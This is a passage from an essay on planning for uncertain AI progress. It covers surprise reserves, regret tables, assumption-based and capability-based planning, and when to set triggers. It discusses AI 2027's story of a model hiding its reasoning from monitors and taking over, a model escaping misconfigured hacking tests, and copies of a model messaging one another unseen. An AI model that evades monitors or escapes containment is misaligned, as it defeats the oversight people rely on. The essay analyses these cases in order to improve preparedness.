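Both estimates can mislead badly. Laplace's rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of failure, but developers may be changing their methods faster than they used to. The rule also relies on very few cases here. Reclassifying one of the two failures as having fitted a scenario would lower the estimate from 30% to 20%, and finding another failure would raise it to 40%.

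The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past ones, which is more reasonable for birds in a wood than for a technology that keeps changing. It also depends on how finely the planner sorts the events in her log. The estimate is 100% if she gives each of the 40 events its own type and 0% if she puts them all in one. She should therefore fix the types before she counts, separating events when her company would prepare for them differently.

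Neither method accounts for how much harm an event would do. A 2% chance of losing control of a model may deserve more attention than a 20% chance of an odd but harmless result. The estimates are useful mainly for questioning a reserve that someone chose by intuition. If the estimate from the records is about 30% and a panel has reserved 3%, the panel should have to explain why this year is different.

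### How AI 2027 narrates superintelligence

*AI 2027* is more open than most scenarios about what it can't know. Its introduction says, "We have set ourselves an impossible task." It compares predicting superhuman AI in 2027 with predicting how a third world war would go, and adds that AI would be an even larger departure from past cases. *AI 2027* still considers the attempt worthwhile, because working out a complete picture revealed overlooked questions, and concrete predictions let people check later who was right.

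In a box at the end of 2026, AI 2027 warns readers to trust its later chapters less. It gives a range of up to about five times faster or slower, which covers only speed, but the events themselves are also uncertain. Stretching the events of 2027 over five years would not change the aims or plans of OpenBrain's models. The box doesn't identify which later statements are forecasts and which are there because the story needed something to happen.

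The story includes a case like the one in the planner's table. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is doing AI research and thinking in an internal code that neither people nor the older model meant to monitor it can read. The narrator still describes Agent-4's aims and its plan to make its successor loyal to itself, which none of the people watching Agent-4 could know at that point in the story. An ordinary forecast could reasonably stop there and list what could still be said.

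This technique is normal in fiction, but in a forecast it hides the gap. The forecast does state elsewhere that the goals of future models are uncertain, and a companion analysis covers the goals they might have. An earlier box explains that a company can train a model to follow written principles but can't check whether the training worked. A reader who follows the plot and skips the boxes could easily miss these cautions.

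The scenario stays detailed after that point. In the ending where the race goes on, superintelligent AI spreads biological weapons through major cities in 2030 and kills almost everyone. This deserves very little confidence as a prediction of method. The authors are describing how a mind far better at planning than they are would act, and Yudkowsky's chess example suggests that they should be more confident about the result than about the moves. The ending is much more defensible as a claim about function, that AI with enough power and the wrong aims could remove the people in its way. The weapons illustrate one way to do it.

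The illustration is still useful because some readers doubt that software could harm anyone without robots, and a concrete route addresses that doubt better than an assurance that a clever machine would think of something. AI 2027 could have kept the route and marked the limit with one sentence at the point where Agent-4's thoughts become unreadable, such as "From here on, we show one of many things a system like this might do." It could also have included a separate estimate of how likely AI was to take control by any means. Graders could then judge that estimate even if the weapons never appeared.

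Scenario sets that only choose positions on axes don't invent a superintelligent system's strategy, but they have no place to record that a possibility lies outside every combination of those positions. GO-Science and CFG explain the limits of their axes in accompanying text, so a reader who looks only at the five stories won't see those limits.

No published AI scenario seems to contain a full entry of the kind described above, with a stopping point, a reason, a reserve and a review date. The procedure combines parts developed for other purposes. Fault trees supply the explicit "all other problems" branch, Shimony and later decision theorists explain why it needs a probability, and Yudkowsky's principle helps decide what the entry can still include. Insurers similarly set aside money for accidents that have happened but have not yet been reported, but they have long records of late claims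 to work from, and AI planners don't. Nobody has tested whether the whole procedure makes AI scenarios more accurate or their readers better prepared.

### Objections to leaving a blank

An event that the planner left undescribed still counts as a surprise of kind, even if a critic might object that a blank can't be wrong. Graders score only the claims that the planner made, and they credit a branch only for events that its readers could have recognised from it.

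An entry with definite answers contains several such claims. One is the 10% chance that the company will reach a particular point by the end of 2027. Another, which could turn out to be false, is that computing power will still limit the research. One outcome can't show whether 10% was a good estimate, but a long series of forecasts and outcomes can show whether a planner's estimates are good. If she reserves 20% for surprises of kind in each of ten years, she should expect such a surprise in about two of them. Six would strongly suggest that she reserves too little, and none would be weak evidence that she reserves too much.

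In practice, a blank gives planners less to act on than a good story does. The security team at the software company can rehearse for the theft of a model in detail, but it can't rehearse for an attack by a method that nobody has described. Still, the entry in the table shows who would have to approve a result they don't understand, and managers can decide now whether those people may refuse. The entry also keeps the company from spending its whole budget on the three stories it can tell. Most of the useful steps a company can take without a story don't depend on how the blank is eventually filled.

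The objection about effort is harder to dismiss, because writing "we can't yet describe this" is much easier than describing a possibility. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* gives good reason for suspicion by listing developments that its author thinks forecasters could have described beforehand. For example, people had spent years discussing whether a dangerous AI system could escape onto the internet. He didn't recall anyone pointing out that companies might connect increasingly capable systems to the internet for profit, and that safety tests might not change the habit of releasing them.

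In fact, the researcher Kaj Sotala replied that he had already written about financial incentives to deploy ever more capable AI in 2015 and 2018. Another reader had bought and partly read a book containing the idea, but had never reached the relevant chapter, chapter 22. Many people in the field had no picture of this possibility, even though one of them had published a description and a diagram of it. Before a planner leaves a branch unnarrated, she should therefore spend a fixed time trying to write it, ask people outside her team to try, and search for anyone who already has. The entry should record what they tried and where they got stuck.

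The essay acknowledges that hindsight may make these developments look more foreseeable than they were. It also argues that early writers on AI risk could not fairly have been expected to foresee the public's reaction to ChatGPT, since many of them expected AI to improve in sudden jumps and not through a long series of useful products. But it places the point at which the possibility became foreseeable sometime between the releases of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, when people could see what a larger language model might do. Planners could reasonably have left this branch blank in 2015, but that would have been hard to excuse by the end of 2020. Regular reviews would have given them about two years to fill it in before ChatGPT appeared.

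## Choosing measures and triggers that do not depend on one story

The planner gives her most likely story only about a one-in-three chance, so a plan that works only in that story will probably fail. She also has a branch she can't describe, and her company can't delay every decision until she can. Researchers at RAND, where Kahn developed his first scenarios, have since created two methods for finding plans that work tolerably well in many futures. Both require an organisation to decide in advance what evidence should make it change its plan.

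### Choosing by regret

Suppose the company can prepare for its next model in three ways. Plan A keeps security and code review as they are and spends the money on products. Plan B strengthens both moderately and keeps extra staff on call. Plan C reorganises the whole company now around a model that can do a month's work. The table gives an invented payoff for each plan at three speeds of AI progress. The regret, in brackets, is the gap between that payoff and the best payoff any of the plans gets at the same speed.

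| Plan | Slow | Continued | Accelerated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| B | 7 (3) | 7 (0) | 5 (4) | 4 |
| C | 2 (8) | 5 (2) | 9 (0) | 8 |

If progress accelerates, Plan A scores 0 and Plan C scores 9, so Plan A's regret is 9. Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is Plan B.

The rule needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody agrees on them, but it can reject a plan that someone with good probabilities would prefer. A manager who gives slow progress a 40% chance, continued progress 50% and accelerated progress 10% expects 7.0 from Plan A and 6.8 from Plan B. The planner can also ask what someone would have to believe to reject B. For example, if slow progress has a 10% chance, Plan C is better than B only if acceleration has more than about a 38% chance. Managers who disagree about the forecast may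 find that none of them thinks acceleration is that likely.

The choice can also depend on a plan that nobody wants. If the planner adds a Plan D with payoffs of 0, 0 and 15, the best payoff under acceleration becomes 15. B's largest regret rises to 10 while C's stays at 8, so the rule now selects C instead of B, even though neither plan has changed and D isn't chosen. The planner should therefore list only plans that the company would seriously consider.

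### Robust decision making

With three plans and three futures, a planner can fill in the table by hand. Robust decision making uses a computer model to test plans in hundreds or thousands of futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle of four steps. Decision-makers agree on their goals, their options and what they don't know. Analysts run the model many times with different assumptions and record how a plan performs. They then search the results for the conditions that separate the plan's failures from its successes. Finally, decision-makers weigh the cost of ways to fix the plan's weaknesses, and repeat the cycle if they aren't satisfied.

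RAND tested a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change, under 200 combinations of assumptions. In nearly 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate, which the agency counted as failure. The high costs arose when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount soaking into underground reserves dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The plan should do reasonably well unless all three happen together.

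The agency then asked which measures it could postpone. RAND tested a version that kept the same first steps but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a preset threshold. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose that version and added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which cut the failures to 25.

Most of the improvement came from monitoring and a trigger, without a better climate forecast. But Lempert and colleagues were describing their own method, and the count assumes that the agency would act when the gap grew too large. The count also isn't a probability, because nobody knows how likely each of the 200 cases is.

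Their other example shows how much a conclusion can depend on one assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 unknowns and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

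Nobody has a model of frontier AI comparable to the water agency's model. Engineers know roughly how rainfall affects water supply, but developers can't calculate how much hacking skill a training run will produce. Running a bad model thousands of times wouldn't make its answers reliable. The planner can still start from her plan and ask which conditions would make it fail.

### Assumption-based planning

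An organisation can look for those conditions without a computer. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, lists assumption-based planning as one of the methods that robust decision making combines. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, developed it for the US Army as a way to test plans that already exist. Suppose the software company's plan relies on engineers reviewing everything the new model writes. The five steps might go like this:

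1. *Find the important assumptions*, whose failure would force a major change of plan. Here, engineers can check code as fast as the model produces it.
2. *Ask how they could fail* within the planning period. The model might write too much code, or code that reviewers can't follow.
3. *Choose signposts*, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption weakening. One might be the share of changes that engineers approve in under a minute.
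4. *Define shaping actions*, which help to keep the assumption true. The company could limit how much code the model may submit each day.
5. *Define hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. The company could keep its previous model running so that it can switch back within an hour.

In the second step, planners consider what could happen, whether or not it is likely. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe, Europeans asked the troops to leave, or the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, although planners would not have picked that as the most plausible of the three.

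Dewar and colleagues asked military officers and analysts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years, to break their habit of extending trends. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before saying what the Army's job was in it. The questions showed which changes the participants thought would matter, such as whether the United Nations had acquired enough military power to enforce its decisions. An AI company could try the same exercise with a three-year sleep. If several people ask a question that no scenario answers, the scenarios may be missing a branch.

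Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same main title, concedes that planners can't hope to find every way a plan could fail. Even finding one may not be enough. Dewar recalls a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economy would keep booming. Its head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully thought it through.

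Little direct evidence shows that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing in the short term can prove it, and they judge the method by whether planners find it useful. Planners could find it useful for clarifying their thinking even if their plans would have failed just as often without it.

### A column with no payoffs

Neither method can supply payoffs for a branch that nobody can describe. In the regret table, the planner's unnarrated branch would be an empty fourth column. If she filled it with guesses, the rule might choose a plan because of numbers she had made up. She can still compare how well the company could react under each plan, by looking at whether it could undo its decisions, what spare resources it would have and how fast it could act.

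Decisions that look similar can differ greatly in how easily they can be reversed. If the company offers its model only through its own servers, it can withdraw access the same day, but if it publishes the model's parameters, other people will keep copies whatever it decides later. Delay can also be irreversible, because a company that puts off making backups until after an attack can't recover what it has lost.

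Spare capacity means people, computing power and money that the company hasn't committed. Suppose it can carry out Plan B with either of two security contracts that cost the same. One is a five-year contract with specialists in preventing model theft, and the other is with general security engineers whom the company can reassign at a week's notice. If theft is the main danger in all the stories, the specialists may look slightly better. But the generalists are the better choice for the blank column, because nobody knows what they will have to do there.

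How quickly a company can respond depends partly on its equipment but often more on who has the authority to act. Being able to shut a model down in a minute helps little if three executives must agree first and one of them cannot be reached.

These qualities lower a plan's score in the futures that the planner can describe, since idle staff look wasteful when nothing goes wrong. She can't calculate how much lower a score to accept, because that would require the missing payoffs. But she can set a limit, such as accepting a plan that scores up to one point less in each known column if it is clearly easier to reverse.

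### What a government must be able to do

Governments have used a similar idea, capability-based planning, for defence and disasters. Here "capability" refers to what a government can do rather than what a model can do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) applies the method to AI and defines each capability as an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.

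The same measure can be useful in many crises, including some that nobody described. If officials can have a customer's computing power cut off, they can do so whether a model has escaped, a thief is running it, or it is doing something nobody predicted. Preparations for one story are less adaptable. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it didn't allow for people who spread Covid without symptoms.

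Mengesha and colleagues begin with a library of scenarios about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type of risk, they choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the outcome, which give eight combinations of answers. They look for scenarios that fit these combinations and prefer the more severe where several fit. They select for variety because a library skewed toward one kind of scenario would also skew the list of capabilities drawn from it. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning involved terrorism.

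They then judge every capability against every scenario:

- Does the scenario call for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, and how much harm would it do?

The first three answers are yes or no, and the last two are on three-point scales. Finally, a government applies a rule to the results. Under a "no-regret" rule, for example, it counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects.

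The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ranking rules. But under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%. A government that prepared only the capabilities that ranked highest overall might coordinate very well but have no way to stop the model. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so missing one could make the others ineffective.

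Mengesha and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, and there are too few ratings for them to be much more. The ratings also depend heavily on guesswork, since no state has ever had to contain an escaped model. Although the method assigns no probabilities, classes with more scenarios implicitly count for more. Counting cyberattacks and a seizure of power equally would mislead officials who think cyberattacks are far more likely.

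The method identifies the capabilities governments would need, but doesn't assess which ones any particular government already has. It may also miss a capability that matters only in a crisis it doesn't describe. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that they don't specify triggers, so officials don't learn when to start funding the capabilities.

### Running a policy through a story

Trying to use a list of capabilities can reveal gaps in it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with an AI policy should write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. If a country would gain by breaking an agreement, the writer has to explain why it doesn't.

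The group found a fault in its own work this way while writing a scenario in which the US and China agree to pause AI development before AI can outperform the best human programmers. A robust agreement would need ways for each country to check on the other, and much of that technology didn't exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed its current policy priorities.

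Another of its examples is less convincing. It places a law that makes developers liable for harm in the world of *AI 2027*, where a company must choose between losing control of its model and losing its lead to a Chinese competitor. Liability hardly affects that choice. But this shows only that the law is a poor answer to that problem. It might still work well against careless releases of ordinary products. The AI Futures Project accepts this point and says that a good scenario for a policy isn't enough to show that the policy is good. The planner should run each plan through several stories, including at least one written by someone who dislikes it.

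In a tabletop exercise, several people decide what happens next. The AI Futures Project says its exercises produce scenarios in which actors roughly follow their incentives, because each participant pursues the goals of an assigned role. One reader of its post objected that real leaders often don't follow their country's interests, and that a public insult might change American policy more than any incentive. Exercises can at least include angry reactions by the players, while written scenarios rarely show governments reacting this way.

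Exercises are good at exposing gaps in a plan, but they are poor evidence of how likely an outcome is, since a few people choose the moves. They are even weaker evidence of what a future model will be able to do, because the organisers or players have to assume its abilities.

### Where to put a trigger

Dewar and colleagues offer a simple way to tell which measures can wait for a warning. If a signpost will show that an assumption is failing while there is still time to carry out the measure, the company can wait for the signpost. If there will be no such warning, the company can wait only if the measure is quick enough to help after the assumption has failed. Otherwise, the company should consider acting now.

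When a measure grows at a steady rate, she can calculate how early the warning must come. Suppose preparation takes L months, the measure doubles every D months, and the company must be ready when it reaches a threshold T. During the preparation, the measure will grow by a factor of 2^(L/D), so the trigger belongs at

T / 2^(L/D)

The planner wants to be ready for a time horizon of 160 hours, or one working month. If preparation takes 12 months and horizons double every 4 months, there will be three doublings in that time, so she should start when they reach 160/8 = 20 hours. If they double every 7 months, she can wait until they reach about 49 hours.

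| Preparation time | Trigger if horizons double every 4 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 95 hours | 119 hours |
| 6 months | 57 hours | 88 hours |
| 12 months | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 18 months | 7 hours | 27 hours |

Her company's current model has a horizon of two working days (16 hours). At the faster rate, the horizon will reach the 20-hour trigger in less than six weeks, and at the slower rate it will reach the 49-hour trigger in about 11 months. The preparation time should also include the time needed to test a model and reach a decision. If that adds three months, the triggers fall to about 12 and 36 hours, and the company is already late on the faster assumption because its model has passed 12 hours.

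Shortening the preparation can help more than improving the forecast. If the company signs contracts and trains staff now, so that the remaining work takes 3 months instead of 12, it can wait until the measure reaches 95 hours, even at the faster rate. By then it would have much better evidence that the preparation was necessary.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but new models arrive in steps. If the next release jumps from 16 to 64 hours, it will pass the 20-hour trigger with only about five months left at the faster rate, instead of twelve. Some measures can pass both the trigger and the threshold in a single release. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, the number of working exploits doubled about six and a half times between one model and the next. For abilities like this, the planner needs a trigger she can observe before the model is finished.

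### When the measure runs out

Both 12-month triggers are above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable, so the planner needs other evidence. If the measured horizon were off by a factor of two, the error would use up one doubling time, or 4 of the company's 12 months at the faster rate.

She could use horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. Models reach 80% success on shorter tasks than they reach 50%, so the measure should stay within range for longer, but she would have to recalculate the threshold. She could also keep records of the company's own work. For each job given to the model, an engineer would estimate how long a person would have needed and note whether the model finished without help. These estimates would be rough and wouldn't allow fair comparisons with other companies, but they would cover the jobs the company cares about.

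For particular dangers, planners can set a trigger below the top of a graded scale, such as Anthropic's five-level scale for exploits. This works only if models remain at the lower levels for some time before reaching the top. Anthropic's previous best model had barely reached the third level before Mythos Preview reached the top, so a trigger at the fourth would have given no warning.

The start of a large training run comes earlier than any test result. Using it as a trigger would cause false alarms, because more computing power doesn't guarantee a particular ability. False alarms are acceptable for measures that take little effort, such as checking who is on call, but not for reorganising the company.

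Finally, she can use a date as a trigger. The company could agree to start preparing on 1 March unless a reliable measurement shows by then that it can wait. Without such a rule, the company is likely to use a missing measurement as an excuse for doing nothing.

### RAND's advice in 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report from early 2026 by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, agrees with much of this. It advises officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around a single estimate. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, and the report recommends treating advanced AI the same way. It also argues for matching the trigger to the policy. Security measures should respond to a model's capabilities before it is released, while help for displaced workers can respond to actual job losses,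 provided that governments have already set up the systems to deliver it.

Sarma and colleagues call for explicit triggers and give two examples. They suggest that planners revise scenarios that assume slow progress if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger is sensible for revising scenarios but late for starting preparation that takes a year. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a model that can do two weeks' work is four months away from doing a month's work.

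They also want much more frequent monitoring, with many imperfect indicators instead of one definitive test. Their table of indicators describes models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. That entry was soon badly outdated, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. This supports their call for frequent monitoring, because a government that checked the table once a year would still have been relying on the old entry.

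However, the report warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because thresholds and suitable responses are hard to specify in advance.

This fits the call for explicit triggers if a trigger starts a reassessment and leaves the response open. But a reassessment can easily end in another reassessment. The company could reasonably compromise by automating actions that are reversible and cause little disruption, such as restricting a model's network access. For more disruptive actions, the trigger could instead lead to a meeting with a deadline, at which managers must either act or record why they didn't.

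RAND disclosed that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the report, while human researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised the text. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and readers can assess the reasoning themselves. But the report argues that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and models built by those organisations drafted most of it. The report also seems to contradict itself at least once. One chapter gives a model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning problems, as roughly 85%, and the next lists ARC-AGI-2 among tasks on which models remain well below expert level. People make such mistakes too, but it is worth checking the report's facts before using them.

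### Developers' thresholds as triggers

AI developers have published their own triggers, called "if-then commitments", in which a company names a dangerous ability and states what it will do if a model acquires it. These commitments don't depend on predicting when that will happen, but they only work if someone recognises that it has.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for hacking. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) paraphrases part of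 this as attacks with "little or no human guidance". A model that needs one hint would meet this looser wording but not the requirement to work without human help.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Although its evaluations were preliminary and it had not classified the model as Critical, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions.

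"Cannot rule out" is a good threshold for a trigger. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have run its most dangerous experiments under its weaker controls. However, such a trigger will sometimes go off for a model that turns out to be less capable.

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that on 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. So crossing the highest threshold changed the terms of the release but didn't prevent it.

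Outsiders had only 25 days between OpenAI's first statement and the classification. A hospital that needs six months to replace old software could not have used that August statement as its trigger. It would have needed an earlier trigger, such as the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and even that would have been a little late.

Outsiders also depend on the developer to apply its own threshold honestly and to act on the result. Mengesha and colleagues point out that published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Commercial pressure can also weaken the promised response. Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. Dewar and colleagues advise that a signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake, and this advice applies to these thresholds too. The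 thresholds are more useful to governments that can test models before release than to those that must rely on a company's announcement.

### What nobody thought to measure

All of these triggers detect only what someone thought to measure. A company could track time horizons, exploits and computing power and still miss copies of a model leaving one another messages, because none of those measures would change.

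The best reply is to put some triggers on boundaries instead of on particular abilities. A model may do harm in many ways, but a test environment has relatively few routes out. In Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests, an alarm on any internet connection could have caught Claude even if nobody had known about the route or imagined why Claude would take it. The same alarm would work for a model with different aims.

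This reply fails when a model causes harm through channels it is allowed to use. If it gives researchers convincing but bad advice, it crosses no boundary. To catch such cases, the planner can add a trigger for events that nobody can explain. For example, if staff still can't explain something a model did after two days, they report it, and someone checks whether it fits any branch of the scenarios.

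A trigger this broad will produce many false alarms. Suppose staff report 200 unexplained events a year and two of them matter. At an hour each, a first look at all of them takes about five working weeks, which a company can easily spare. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder, since someone who finds nothing in the first 90 reports may skim the next ten. The planner can rotate the job and occasionally include a staged event to check that someone notices.
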